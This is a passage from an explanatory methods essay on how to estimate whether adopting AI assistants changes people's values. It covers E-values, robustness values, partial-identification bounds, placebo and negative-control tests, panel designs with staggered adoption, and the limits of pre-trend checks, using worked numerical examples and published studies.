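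Principled refusers create a further problem because, as *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) points out, a single person who was certain to end up in one group makes the true Γ infinite. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) gets around this by limiting the bias in most pairs and allowing any amount in the rest. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 non-adopters would never have used AI, and all 50 care more about tradition than the adopters they are paired with. In the other 950 pairs, the adopter cares less about tradition in 506. That is barely significant even if those pairs have no hidden bias, so 50 unnoticed refusers would be nearly enough to overturn the finding.

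### The E-value and its critics

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simpler measure for risk ratios. If 60% of adopters and 40% of comparable non-adopters say that adventure is important to them, the risk ratio (RR) is 1.5. The E-value is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.4

An unmeasured trait could account for the whole ratio if it were 2.4 times as common among adopters and made people 2.4 times as likely to value adventure. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. When the links have strengths a and b, the trait can reduce the risk ratio by at most this factor:

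bias factor = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed babies. The E-value is 7.2. The researchers hadn't adjusted for mothers' smoking, but if smoking quadrupled the risk and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, the bias factor would be 8 / 5 = 1.6. The risk ratio would still be 3.9 / 1.6 = 2.4.

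Values questionnaires produce averages, so researchers must convert the standardized difference between groups (d) to an approximate risk ratio, RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d), before calculating an E-value. An effect of d = 0.5 has an E-value of 2.5, and an effect of d = 0.1 has one of 1.4. For the smaller effect, with 1,000 people in each group, the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest zero is only 1.1, so almost any unmeasured difference between the groups could make the result statistically insignificant.

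Critics object that the E-value only restates the risk ratio on another scale and contains no information about actual confounders. It also describes an extreme case. MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis* that the E-value relies on an assumption about how common the confounder is. For a risk ratio of 1.5, the formula corresponds to a trait that every adopter has and 42% of non-adopters have. If half of adopters and 21% of non-adopters had it, the trait would still be 2.4 times as common among adopters, but it would account for a risk ratio of only 1.3.

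The E-value can mislead in both directions, as Sjölander and Greenland (2022) show in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to compare psychiatric diagnoses among people who had and hadn't taken certain painkillers. Adjusting for 14 characteristics gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the truth. Without adjustment, the ratio was 1.24, with an E-value of 1.8. Together, the 14 omitted characteristics had links of strength 9.9 and 261, far above 1.8, yet they biased the ratio by only 7%. A low E-value can therefore be needlessly alarming, and a high one can be falsely reassuring because many modest confounders can add up to a very strong one.

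E-values seem to have little influence on researchers' conclusions. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, collected 516 E-values from 87 papers. The median E-value was 1.82 in papers whose researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 in papers whose researchers thought it was likely. Only 19 of the papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders known in their field.

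*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) converts E-values into probabilities. For an environmental health study with an E-value of 4.25, it puts the chance that confounding could explain the whole result at about 0.4%. This probability depends on what researchers assume beforehand about how strong confounders usually are, and research on AI and values is too new to provide a good basis for that assumption.

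VanderWeele, one of the E-value's inventors, and Mathur set a limit on its use in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020). They say that a study that leaves three or four important known confounders unmeasured probably can't produce a reasonable estimate at all. A typical survey of AI use omits at least three: earlier values, openness to experience and moral objections to AI.

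### The robustness value

For averages adjusted by linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, offer an exact measure. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both adoption and the value that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. "Remaining" means the variation that the measured characteristics leave unexplained. The calculation needs only the estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of people surveyed:

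f = t / √(degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

With t = 5 and 2,000 degrees of freedom, f² is 0.0125 and the robustness value is 0.106. A confounder that explained 10.6% of the remaining variation in both adoption and the value would reduce the estimate to zero. One that explained 6.6% of each could make it statistically insignificant. If the survey has equal numbers of adopters and non-adopters, the estimate is about 0.22 standard deviations. If a survey of 200,000 people found the same gap, t would rise to 50, but the robustness value would stay at 10.6% because f stays the same.

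A confounder must have a correlation of about 0.33 to explain 10.6% of the variation. That seems a strong requirement, because early mobile-phone users in Schwartz's Italian sample differed from non-users by only a little over 0.25 standard deviations on several values. If the groups are of equal size, a value with a gap of 0.25 explains only about 1.5% of the variation in adoption.

However, a confounder doesn't have to be equally strong on both sides. People's earlier values may have a weak link with adoption but a very strong one with their later values. Cinelli and Hazlett's formula for unequal strengths is:

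share of the estimate removed = √(V × D / (1 − D)) / f

D is the share of the remaining variation in adoption that the confounder explains, and V is the corresponding share for the value. The table applies this to the estimate of 0.22 under three assumptions: earlier values explain half the variation in later ones, moral objections correlate at 0.2 with the value, and the odds of adoption fall with those objections as steeply as before.

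| Unmeasured confounder | Adoption explained (D) | Value explained (V) | Estimate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong on both sides | 10.6% | 10.6% | 100% |
| Moral objections to AI | 7% | 4% | 48% |
| Earlier values, initial gap of 0.25 | 1.5% | 50% | 79% |
| Earlier values, initial gap of 0.32 | 2.4% | 50% | 100% |
| Explains everything left in the value | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

A gap in earlier values as large as the one between phone users and non-users would remove about four-fifths of the estimate, even though it explains only 1.5% of the variation in who adopts. The four-fifths may be too high, because some of the phone gap presumably came from age, which a study of AI would adjust for. But a researcher who only compared the 1.5% with the robustness value of 10.6% would be badly misled. Moral objections explain less than 10.6% of the variation in both adoption and the outcome,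 and would still remove about half the estimate.

### Why comparisons with measured traits are too optimistic

Researchers rarely know how strong an unmeasured confounder is, so they often compare it with a variable they did measure. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate this with a study of Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages held more favorable attitudes to peace. A confounder three times as strongly related as gender to both injury and attitudes would still leave 32% of the estimate. This comparison is informative because gender was plausibly the main factor in who was harmed within a village. Attackers bombed villages indiscriminately but singled out women for sexual violence.

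No measured characteristic has that role when people refuse AI because of their values. Suppose that education explains 1% of the remaining variation in adoption and 3% of the remaining variation in later concern for tradition. A researcher could truthfully report that a confounder three times as strong as education would remove less than half of the estimate of 0.22. But earlier concern for tradition would remove all of it if it were 2.4 times as strongly related to adoption as education is and 17 times as strongly related to later concern for tradition. A multiple of 17 is plausible because the confounder is an earlier version of the outcome.

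Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak benchmarks make a result look more robust than it is. Taking a benchmark's strength directly from the regression can also mislead. In one of their simulations, the true effect was zero, but omitting a confounder exactly as strong as a measured one produced an estimate of 0.5. An informal comparison with the measured confounder suggested that adjusting for the omitted one would still leave an effect of 0.31. Their corrected method gave zero.

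Measured characteristics can also be related to the unmeasured conviction. Religiosity, for example, is related to religious objections to AI, so adjusting for it removes only some of the bias from those objections. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness in this situation. Some economists treat a result as robust if unmeasured characteristics would have to matter more than measured ones to overturn it. According to *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025), that cut-off is generally wrong, partly because it depends on which characteristics a survey happened to include.

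These calculations show how much confounding an estimate could withstand, but they do not reduce its bias, and researchers must still judge whether that much confounding exists. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore do not name a robustness value that is high enough for every study. A value of 15% might be reassuring if an employer decided who got a chatbot, using criteria the researchers had recorded. It would be much less reassuring if people chose for themselves, for reasons the researchers had not recorded.

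### What the data imply without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski instead asked what researchers can conclude if they assume nothing about selection. In the example from the start, adopters average 4.6 for self-direction on a scale from 1 to 6. Their average without AI is unknown, but it can't be below 1 or above 6. The effect on adopters must therefore lie between 4.6 − 6 = −1.4 and 4.6 − 1 = 3.6.

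This calculation doesn't use non-adopters' scores. Without an assumption connecting the two groups, no survey of non-adopters, however large, would help estimate AI's effect on adopters.

Non-adopters help only a little in estimating the average effect on the whole population. Suppose 60% of people are adopters, and that on a scale from 1 to 6 adopters average 4.6 and non-adopters 4.0. Everyone's average with AI then lies between 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.16 and 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.16. Everyone's average without AI lies between 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 and 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2. The effect is therefore between −2.04 and 2.96. Before the survey it could have been anywhere from −5 to 5, so the data have halved the range. As *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) notes, these worst-case bounds always include zero, so they can never establish that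 AI has had any effect.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For the effect on adopters:

| Assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | 3.6 |
| Without AI, adopters would have averaged at least as high as non-adopters | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| In addition, AI lowered nobody's self-direction | 0 | 0.6 |
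| Without AI, adopters would have averaged 0.3 to 0.5 higher than non-adopters | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first assumption seems reasonable for early adopters, given what Schwartz found about mobile phones. The second is hard to defend, because it assumes half of what researchers want to find out. The last is the most useful, and researchers could base it on surveys from before AI assistants existed. In panel studies, researchers can similarly assume a limit on how far the two groups could have departed from parallel trends.

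### Comparing future adopters before ChatGPT

The most direct check is a placebo test like the one on job trainees' earnings, but with values recorded before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hardly anyone had used an AI assistant by then, so almost any gap between future adopters and non-adopters must come from selection.

Vaccine researchers have made a similar comparison. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* followed about 140,000 people aged 65 and over in Manitoba, Canada, through six winters. Vaccinated people were less likely to die or be hospitalized with respiratory illness, but the apparent protection was greater before the flu season began than during it. A vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so vaccinated people were probably healthier already. Adjusting for age, income, illness and earlier vaccinations made the apparent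 protection even larger.

Some researchers replied that a little flu circulates outside the season. According to *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, another team then found that the off-season benefit disappeared when they used a method closer to random assignment, which supports selection as the explanation. The period before exposure is easier to define for AI, since nobody could use ChatGPT before its release.

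In the earlier example, the gap in self-direction was 0.4 before AI assistants appeared and 0.6 afterwards, but AI caused only half of the increase. The check can show that there was selection, but not how much of the later gap is due to selection.

Finding no earlier gap between the groups is encouraging only if the survey was large. With 1,000 people in each group, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of almost 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as large as an AI effect of 0.1. With 5,000 in each group, the largest compatible gap falls to about 0.04.

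Researchers who match adopters and non-adopters on their 2021 scores can't also use those scores to test the match, but they can use an older score, such as one from 2018. If adopters and non-adopters with the same 2021 score had different scores in 2018, the matching has missed a difference between the groups. The cause could be measurement error in the 2021 questionnaire, or one group's values may already have been changing.

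Those two problems can also hide each other. In the earlier example of noisy questionnaires, adopters were really 0.15 points higher in 2021 than non-adopters with the same measured scores. Suppose the adopters had also been rising by 0.05 points a year relative to the non-adopters. The two groups would then have been equal in 2018 and would have passed the test. At the same rate, the adopters would be 0.15 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.40 points ahead by 2026, even if AI had no effect. A third survey from before 2021 would help reveal the trend.

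### Values that AI is unlikely to have changed

Many studies have no surveys from before 2022, but they can use a negative control outcome instead. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) describes this method for observational research. Researchers repeat their analysis with an outcome that AI shouldn't have affected. If adopters and non-adopters still differ on it, something other than AI accounts for the difference.

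According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, the exposure must have no causal effect on the control outcome, and the control outcome must share its unmeasured confounders with the main outcome. A study of programmers who use AI only to write code might test whether AI changes how much they value achievement, with concern for nature as the control outcome. AI has no obvious way to change how much these programmers care about nature. But if some of their colleagues refuse AI to protect the climate, the two groups will differ in their concern for nature, and the researchers will learn that the comparison group includes refusers.

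It is difficult to find a value that meets both conditions. Neighboring values on Schwartz's circle tend to share confounders, but anything that changes one will probably change the other. Values further apart may have different confounders, and someone who talks to a chatbot about everything could be influenced on any of the ten values. Correcting for people's average answers adds a small complication because it makes the scores relative. If AI raises one value by 0.1 points, the corrected scores of the other nine each fall by 0.01.

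Facts from before 2022 avoid this problem. A researcher studying tradition could ask adults how often their family attended religious services when they were children. If adopters and non-adopters still differ on this after adjustment, the adjustment hasn't fully accounted for religious upbringing, and the groups' concern for tradition probably differs for the same reason. Asking what type of school they attended might be safer, since people are less likely to misremember that.

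A failed test doesn't always mean that the main estimate is confounded. *Negative controls*, a later paper with the same short title, points out that measurement error or missing data can also cause a difference in the control outcome, and that confounders that affect the control outcome may not affect the main one. In the programmers' case, refusers' concern for the climate might be unrelated to how much they value achievement.

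Researchers can also repeat the comparison with another technology, such as contactless payment cards. These cards are unlikely to change how much anyone values tradition, but people who dislike new things may avoid both. If card users and non-users differ by 0.2 standard deviations on tradition after the same adjustments, a gap of the same size between AI adopters and non-adopters is weak evidence that AI changed anything. The cards would be a poor test for bias from moral objections to AI, because someone who refuses chatbots on principle may still use the cards.

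## Panels that follow the same people before and after adoption

A panel lets researchers compare each person's answers before and after adoption instead of matching adopters with similar non-adopters. This removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same and affects their values by a constant amount, even if nobody measured it. That can include upbringing, temperament and long-held convictions, which matching can account for only if a survey recorded them.

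### How fixed effects remove stable differences

The standard model gives each person a constant of their own, called a fixed effect:

score of person i in year t = constant for person i + change common to everyone by year t + effect × (1 if using AI, otherwise 0) + noise

A secular programmer might score 4.8 for self-direction in 2021 and 5.1 in 2026, after adopting AI, while a devout roofer who doesn't adopt it scores 3.2 and then 3.3. Subtracting each person's first score from their second removes that person's constant. The programmer's score rises by 0.3 and the roofer's by 0.1, so the estimated effect of adoption is 0.2. Researchers make the same comparison between the average changes of many adopters and non-adopters, a method called difference-in-differences. With two surveys, it gives the same estimate as the fixed-effects model.

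Non-adopters only have to show the common change, so their values can differ from adopters' values at the start. They must change by the same amount as adopters would have changed without AI, an assumption called parallel trends. This makes more non-adopters usable than matching does, though the answer scale sets a limit. Refusers who already average 5.8 out of 6 on universalism can rise by at most 0.2, even if the common change is larger.

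### When adopters would have changed differently anyway

Age is the most predictable reason for trends to differ, because values change faster in youth. In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues found no change in the oldest generation. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues followed 465 high-school students from about age 15 to 18 and found that they came to care more about nature and about having power over others. Researchers who compared teenage adopters with middle-aged non-adopters might attribute both changes to AI.

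Events can also affect future AI adopters and non-adopters differently. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. *Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) estimates that the political views of daily Twitter users then moved right by about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations relative to everyone else's. Any study of values before and after ChatGPT covers the same period. If 40% of future adopters and 15% of future non-adopters used Twitter daily, the sale would have moved adopters' average about 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.01 standard deviations to the right relative to non-adopters'. That is small, but inflation, wars and elections may also have affected the two groups differently.

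The hardest case is when a change in someone's life or outlook leads them to adopt AI. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) raise this problem for their browsing records from more than 200,000 US households in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*. Someone who goes back to university may start using ChatGPT and meet people with new ideas in the same month. A fixed effect can't remove the influence of these new acquaintances, because they weren't in the student's life before.

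### What the Twitter study did to defend its comparison

The Twitter study is a good model for research on AI because it tested the parallel trends assumption in several ways. Serlin and Yorgason used 8,362 members of a Pew panel and 145 social and political questions that Pew had asked both before and after the sale. They compared people who used Twitter every day in May 2021 with people who used it less often or not at all. Their model included a separate constant for each person on each question, and a change shared by everyone for each question in each survey.

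After the sale of Twitter, daily users' answers shifted 0.036 standard deviations in a conservative direction relative to other people's. The estimate was 0.038 when the researchers allowed a different trend for every combination of age, gender, race, education and party. Daily users had not been moving to the right before the sale. People who used other social networks, but not Twitter every day, showed little or no similar shift.

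The researchers also used demographic data to predict who would use Twitter daily, and found that the views of people who fitted the profile but weren't daily users didn't shift. A study of AI could make the same check on people who seem likely to use chatbots but don't. If their values change as much as adopters' values, AI use is probably not the reason adopters changed, unless AI is influencing the non-users indirectly.

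Classifying people by their use in 2021 mattered because liberals were more likely to leave Twitter after the sale. A study of only the people who stayed would have excluded many of those who disliked the change most.

The parallel with AI is imperfect because Twitter's users didn't choose the sale, whereas most people choose to adopt AI. A closer parallel would be a company changing the character of a chatbot that people already use. The Twitter study also measured opinions rather than values. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values and social attitudes*, a 2025 panel study, examined both and found that values seemed to influence attitudes more than the reverse. A small shift in political opinions may therefore leave values almost unchanged.

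### People who adopt later as the comparison group

Researchers can leave out people who never adopt AI and compare early adopters with people who adopt later. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, did this with browsing records from 2022 and 2023. Of 74,940 people who were regularly online, they kept only the 2,041 who used a language model in at least three consecutive weeks, because people who never adopt may differ systematically from those who do. They found that adopters' use of search engines fell gradually, by more than 20% after about 20 weeks.

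When people adopt at different times, the ordinary fixed-effects model can give badly wrong estimates. In this invented example, the two groups are the same size, and neither group's self-direction would have changed without AI.

| Group | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2023 | 4.50 | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Adopted in 2025 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.30 |

By 2024, AI had raised the early adopters' scores by 0.10. By 2026, it had raised them by 0.25 in total and the late adopters' scores by 0.10. These effects average 0.15, but the fixed-effects model estimates 0.025. For 2022 to 2024, the model correctly compares early adopters with people who hadn't adopted yet, which gives an effect of 0.10. For 2024 to 2026, it compares late adopters with early adopters, whose scores AI raised by another 0.15 over the same period. The late adopters' rise of 0.10 therefore looks like an effect of −0.05,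 and the model averages this with the 0.10 from the first period.

Padilla and colleagues used a method by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna that avoids this error. It calculates a separate effect for each group of adopters at each date:

effect at date t on people who adopted at date g = their average change since just before g − the average change over the same period among people who had not adopted by t

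In the example, this gives the correct effect of 0.10 for early adopters in 2024, but no estimate for 2026, because everyone has adopted by then. Later adopters can serve as a comparison group only until they start using AI themselves, so measuring the effect of ten years of AI use still requires people who go ten years without it.

Later adopters can also be a biased comparison group. If people took up AI in 2025 because they had been growing more adventurous since 2023, their values were already changing while they served as the comparison group. AI's effect on early adopters' interest in novelty would then look smaller than it was.

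### How much adults' values change

If few adults change their values, adopters and non-adopters have less room to drift apart for reasons unrelated to AI. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two simple models of how people answer the same question over the years:

active updating: answer = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer = fixed baseline + temporary influences

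In the first model, a new influence affects every later answer, while in the second, people return to their baseline. Three surveys are enough to compare the models. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than their first answer does, whereas if they are settled, both should predict it equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions about attitudes and behavior from a US survey that interviewed people three times between 2006 and 2014. Overall, the results fit settled dispositions better than lasting change. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among young people, and more common in public behavior than in private attitudes.

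A second analysis in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) examined the same questions separately in each of three panels, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the sets, active updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Updating fitted better in all three panels for only three questions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. However, half of the sets on religious behavior, such as attending church, showed signs of updating. The method can detect lasting change but can't show how many people changed.

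Studies that follow people for longer find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout their lives. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a lot from year to year. These results can fit with those of shorter studies, because a change of 0.02 standard deviations a year adds up to only 0.08 in four years, which is easy to miss, but to 0.4 in twenty.

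In research on AI, a difference between one survey before adoption and one after it may therefore be temporary. Researchers need at least two surveys after adoption to see whether people return to where they started.

### How many people a panel needs

A panel's precision depends on how strongly people's scores in one survey correlate with their scores in the next. With n people in each group and a correlation of r, the smallest difference in change that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is:

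smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(4 × (1 − r) / n)

With 1,000 people in each group and a correlation of 0.7, this is 2.8 × √0.0012, or about 0.10.

| Adopters | Non-adopters | Correlation between surveys | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

At a correlation of 0.5, comparing changes is no more precise than comparing the groups in a single survey. Below that, subtracting the earlier scores adds more noise than it removes, although it still removes the bias from stable differences between the groups. In the last row, AI has spread further. The panel still has 2,000 members, but only 200 are non-adopters, which is too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.1.

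Serlin and Yorgason could detect a shift of 0.036 partly because they combined 145 questions, which averages out much of the noise in each answer. The 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire has only two or three questions per value. Combining neighboring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, would give a more reliable score, but researchers then couldn't tell which of the two had changed.

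### Why similar trends in the past are weak evidence

Researchers often defend the assumption of parallel trends by showing that the two groups changed in similar ways beforehand. Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* examined how well this check works in 12 papers from leading economics journals. For each paper, Roth calculated how large a steady difference in trends would have to be for the check to detect it half the time. In the worst case, a difference that size would bias the result by more than the whole effect the paper reported.

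A values panel could easily have the same problem. For example, a panel might survey 1,000 adopters and 1,000 non-adopters in 2018, 2021 and 2026, with a correlation of 0.7 between people's scores in any two surveys. If AI had no effect but adopters' self-direction rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year relative to non-adopters', the difference would grow by 0.06 between 2018 and 2021, which a standard test would detect only about 41% of the time. The difference would grow by another 0.10 between 2021 and 2026, and researchers who had not detected the earlier growth would probably attribute this to AI.

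Passing the test can make the bias worse. If adopters' average in 2021 is too low by chance, their earlier rise looks smaller and their later rise looks larger. Among panels that pass the test in this example, the average bias is 0.11 rather than 0.10. In most of the papers Roth examined, the bias was also larger among results that passed, and in some cases it could double.

Even a perfect test of whether two groups changed in parallel before adoption could not show that they would have continued to do so without it. Roth points out elsewhere that two groups may change in parallel for years only because there is no recession, then diverge when a recession affects one of them more.

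Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, propose calculating a range of possible effects instead of assuming that trends are exactly parallel. One version, available in the software package *HonestDiD*, assumes that without AI, the later difference in trends would have been at most M times the largest earlier one. Suppose adopters' self-direction rose by 0.05 points more than non-adopters' from 2016 to 2021, and by 0.20 more from 2021 to 2026. If M is 1, the effect of AI lies between 0.15 and 0.25. If M is 2, it lies between 0.10 and 0.30. The range doesn't reach zero until M is 4. Sampling error would widen all these ranges.

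Researchers can't determine M from the data. A researcher who thinks the years after 2021 affected the two groups more unequally than the five years before should choose an M above 1. If researchers report the smallest M at which the range includes zero, readers can judge whether a divergence that large is plausible.

### Lord's paradox

Two researchers can reach different conclusions from the same panel even if neither miscalculates. In 1967, the psychologist Frederic Lord described two imaginary statisticians who study how a university's food affects the weight of male and female students. Neither group's average weight changes during the year. The first statistician compares the changes and finds no difference between the sexes. The second compares men and women who weighed the same at the start and finds that the men end up heavier.

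The second result arises because a man who weighs the same as a woman is probably light for a man, while she is probably heavy for a woman. If part of each person's difference from their group's average is temporary, he will tend to gain weight and she will tend to lose it. The same problem occurs in the earlier example of noisy questionnaires. If nobody's true values changed and AI had no effect, comparing changes would correctly give zero, but matching on the 2021 scores would give an apparent effect of 0.15.

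The right analysis depends on why people adopt AI. If long-standing differences in values led to adoption, and would have stayed the same without AI, it is right to compare adopters' changes with non-adopters' changes. If people adopted because of a passing mood that the first survey happened to record, they would have returned to normal anyway, and it is better to compare adopters and non-adopters with the same starting score. The evidence that people's values are settled favors comparing changes for most topics, but there is little evidence about what makes someone try a chatbot. Reporting both results would be sensible, as would caution if they disagree.

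In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to do so later, and heavier later use was associated with lower well-being, even after adjusting for well-being at the start. However, the follow-up survey measured use and well-being at the same time, so people may have used the chatbot more because their lives got worse during the year.

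### What panels of AI users have found

No published panel appears to have measured people's basic values before they adopted AI and then compared how those values changed in adopters and non-adopters; the existing panels measure other things.

| Panel | People | Period covered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | 12 months | Loneliness and social use of chatbots |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 | About 12 months | Well-being and use of Character.AI |
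| Japanese adults | 3,533 | 6 months | Well-being and uses of ChatGPT |
| Chinese painters | 17 | 2021 to 2025 | Use of AI and attitudes toward it |
| Tübingen survey | US sample | September 2024 to July 2025 | Use, knowledge and perceptions of AI |
| Angrisani and colleagues | 12,224 | 1 year | Awareness, use and perceptions of language models |

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use of chatbots also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory.

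If loneliness leads people to chatbots, a simple before-and-after comparison will mislead. Many people would start using a chatbot when they are unusually lonely and would have felt better a few months later anyway, so the chatbot would seem to have helped. Life events are less clearly a problem in this panel. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that events such as a breakup or a move did not predict an increase in social chatbot use.

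The result also depended on the measure. Isolation was measured with a single question about the past four months. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people with less connection later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. Dunn said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that she wouldn't necessarily expect chatbots to reshape people's whole self-image. Values are probably more like the stable measure than like recent feelings of isolation, so this finding is a reason to expect chatbots to have small effects on them.

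In the Japanese panel, comparing levels and comparing changes gave different results. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) reports that people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and had lower well-being at a single point in time. Over the six months, however, changes in this use were not linked to changes in loneliness or well-being. The study suggests that the effects may be short-lived, but selection would produce the same pattern if lonely people are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice.

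*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began before ChatGPT and followed 17 Chinese digital painters from resistance to regular use of AI. Every year, the painters answered the same 12 questions on a scale from 0 to 10 and gave long interviews. Their average attitude to using AI in creative work fell from 2.18 in 2021 to 1.20 in 2022, then rose to 8.07 in 2024 and was 7.57 in 2025. Many described adopting AI reluctantly, under pressure from their peers. Yet they became more convinced that the copyright and authorship of AI-made work needed clarifying, and their average rating on this question rose from 7.82 to 9.57.

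People who firmly reject AI can become users within two or three years without giving up the concern behind their objections. A researcher who treated the painters in this study as permanent refusers in 2022 would have lost the comparison group by 2024. But the study had no comparison group of its own, so it can't separate the effect of using AI from the effects of better tools, a changing job market or colleagues' opinions.

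The Tübingen survey, run by a German research institute, has the most frequent measurements. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, contains six surveys of Americans, taken two months apart. The short gaps make it easier to tell whether a change came before or after someone started using AI. But the first survey took place almost two years after ChatGPT's release, and the six surveys span ten months, a short time for lasting goals to change.

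### Finding values from before 2022

Nobody can now survey people as they were before ChatGPT, so the best baselines are in panels that already existed. Researchers could ask members of panels like the ones Lersch analyzed when they started using AI and how often they use it. This would work only for values that a panel measured before 2022 and measures again with the same questions. Pew already has some of the data needed to study opinions this way, because its panel answered the 145 questions in the Twitter study before and after October 2022, and Pew also surveys Americans about chatbots.

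Records of behavior can sometimes replace missing answers. Blank and colleagues had browsing records from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Similar records might show how often people visited religious or political websites. But a visit is only a rough sign of a person's values, and Blank and colleagues' records didn't include browsing on phones.

Researchers could instead recruit a new panel and wait for its non-adopters to start using AI, but the panel would have to be large. In Pew's 2026 survey, about 11% of adults were non-users who thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. Even if all of them did, the panel would need roughly 9,300 members to include 1,000 new adopters.

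### People who stop answering

Only 979 (46%) of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. If a values panel started with 1,000 people in each group and kept the same share, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would rise from 0.10 to about 0.14 standard deviations.

Dropout causes bias when people leave because they are changing, or because of something that also changes their values. If traditional people are more likely to leave but would have changed as much as everyone else, comparing the remaining members with their own past still works. Suppose AI lowered conformity by 0.10 among the 46% of adopters who stayed. The average reduction across all adopters would be about 0.05 if AI had no effect on those who left, and about 0.15 if it lowered their conformity by 0.20. Vaisey and Kiley note that their own method could underestimate lasting change because of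 this kind of dropout.

Too few painters dropped out to explain the result. Four of the 17 had left by 2024. Even if all four had kept the group's 2022 average attitude of 1.20, the overall average in 2025 would still have been about 6.1.

### Questions that change their meaning

Answers to the same panel question about AI can change from year to year because the software has changed. In 2021, one of the painters described generative AI as a toy. Agreement that AI can reproduce some aspects of artistic style rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 6.43 in 2024, and much of that rise probably reflects better software rather than a change in the painters.

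Sometimes researchers change the question between surveys. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to choose one main reason for using chatbots, and a year later asked them to rate each reason separately. Someone who used Character.AI mainly for entertainment but also for company would not have counted as a companionship user in the first survey, but could have scored highly for companionship in the second without changing their behavior.

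Questions about values rarely mention AI, but using AI can still change how people interpret them. Schwartz's questionnaire measures self-direction partly by asking people how much they resemble someone who likes to think up new ideas. After years of asking a chatbot for ideas, an adopter may decide that this doesn't count as thinking them up, and may report less of a resemblance. A non-adopter would read the question as before, so the two groups' answers would diverge even if neither group cared any less about independence.

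Researchers can look for this by checking whether answers to questions about the same value still move together, which statisticians call testing for measurement invariance. The questionnaire also describes someone who likes to make their own decisions. If adopters' answers about ideas fall by 0.3 points and their answers about decisions stay the same, their self-direction score falls by 0.15. A general loss of interest in independence should have lowered both answers, so researchers would have reason to suspect the question about ideas. They couldn't be sure, because AI might really have made people care less about having their own ideas but not about making their own decisions.

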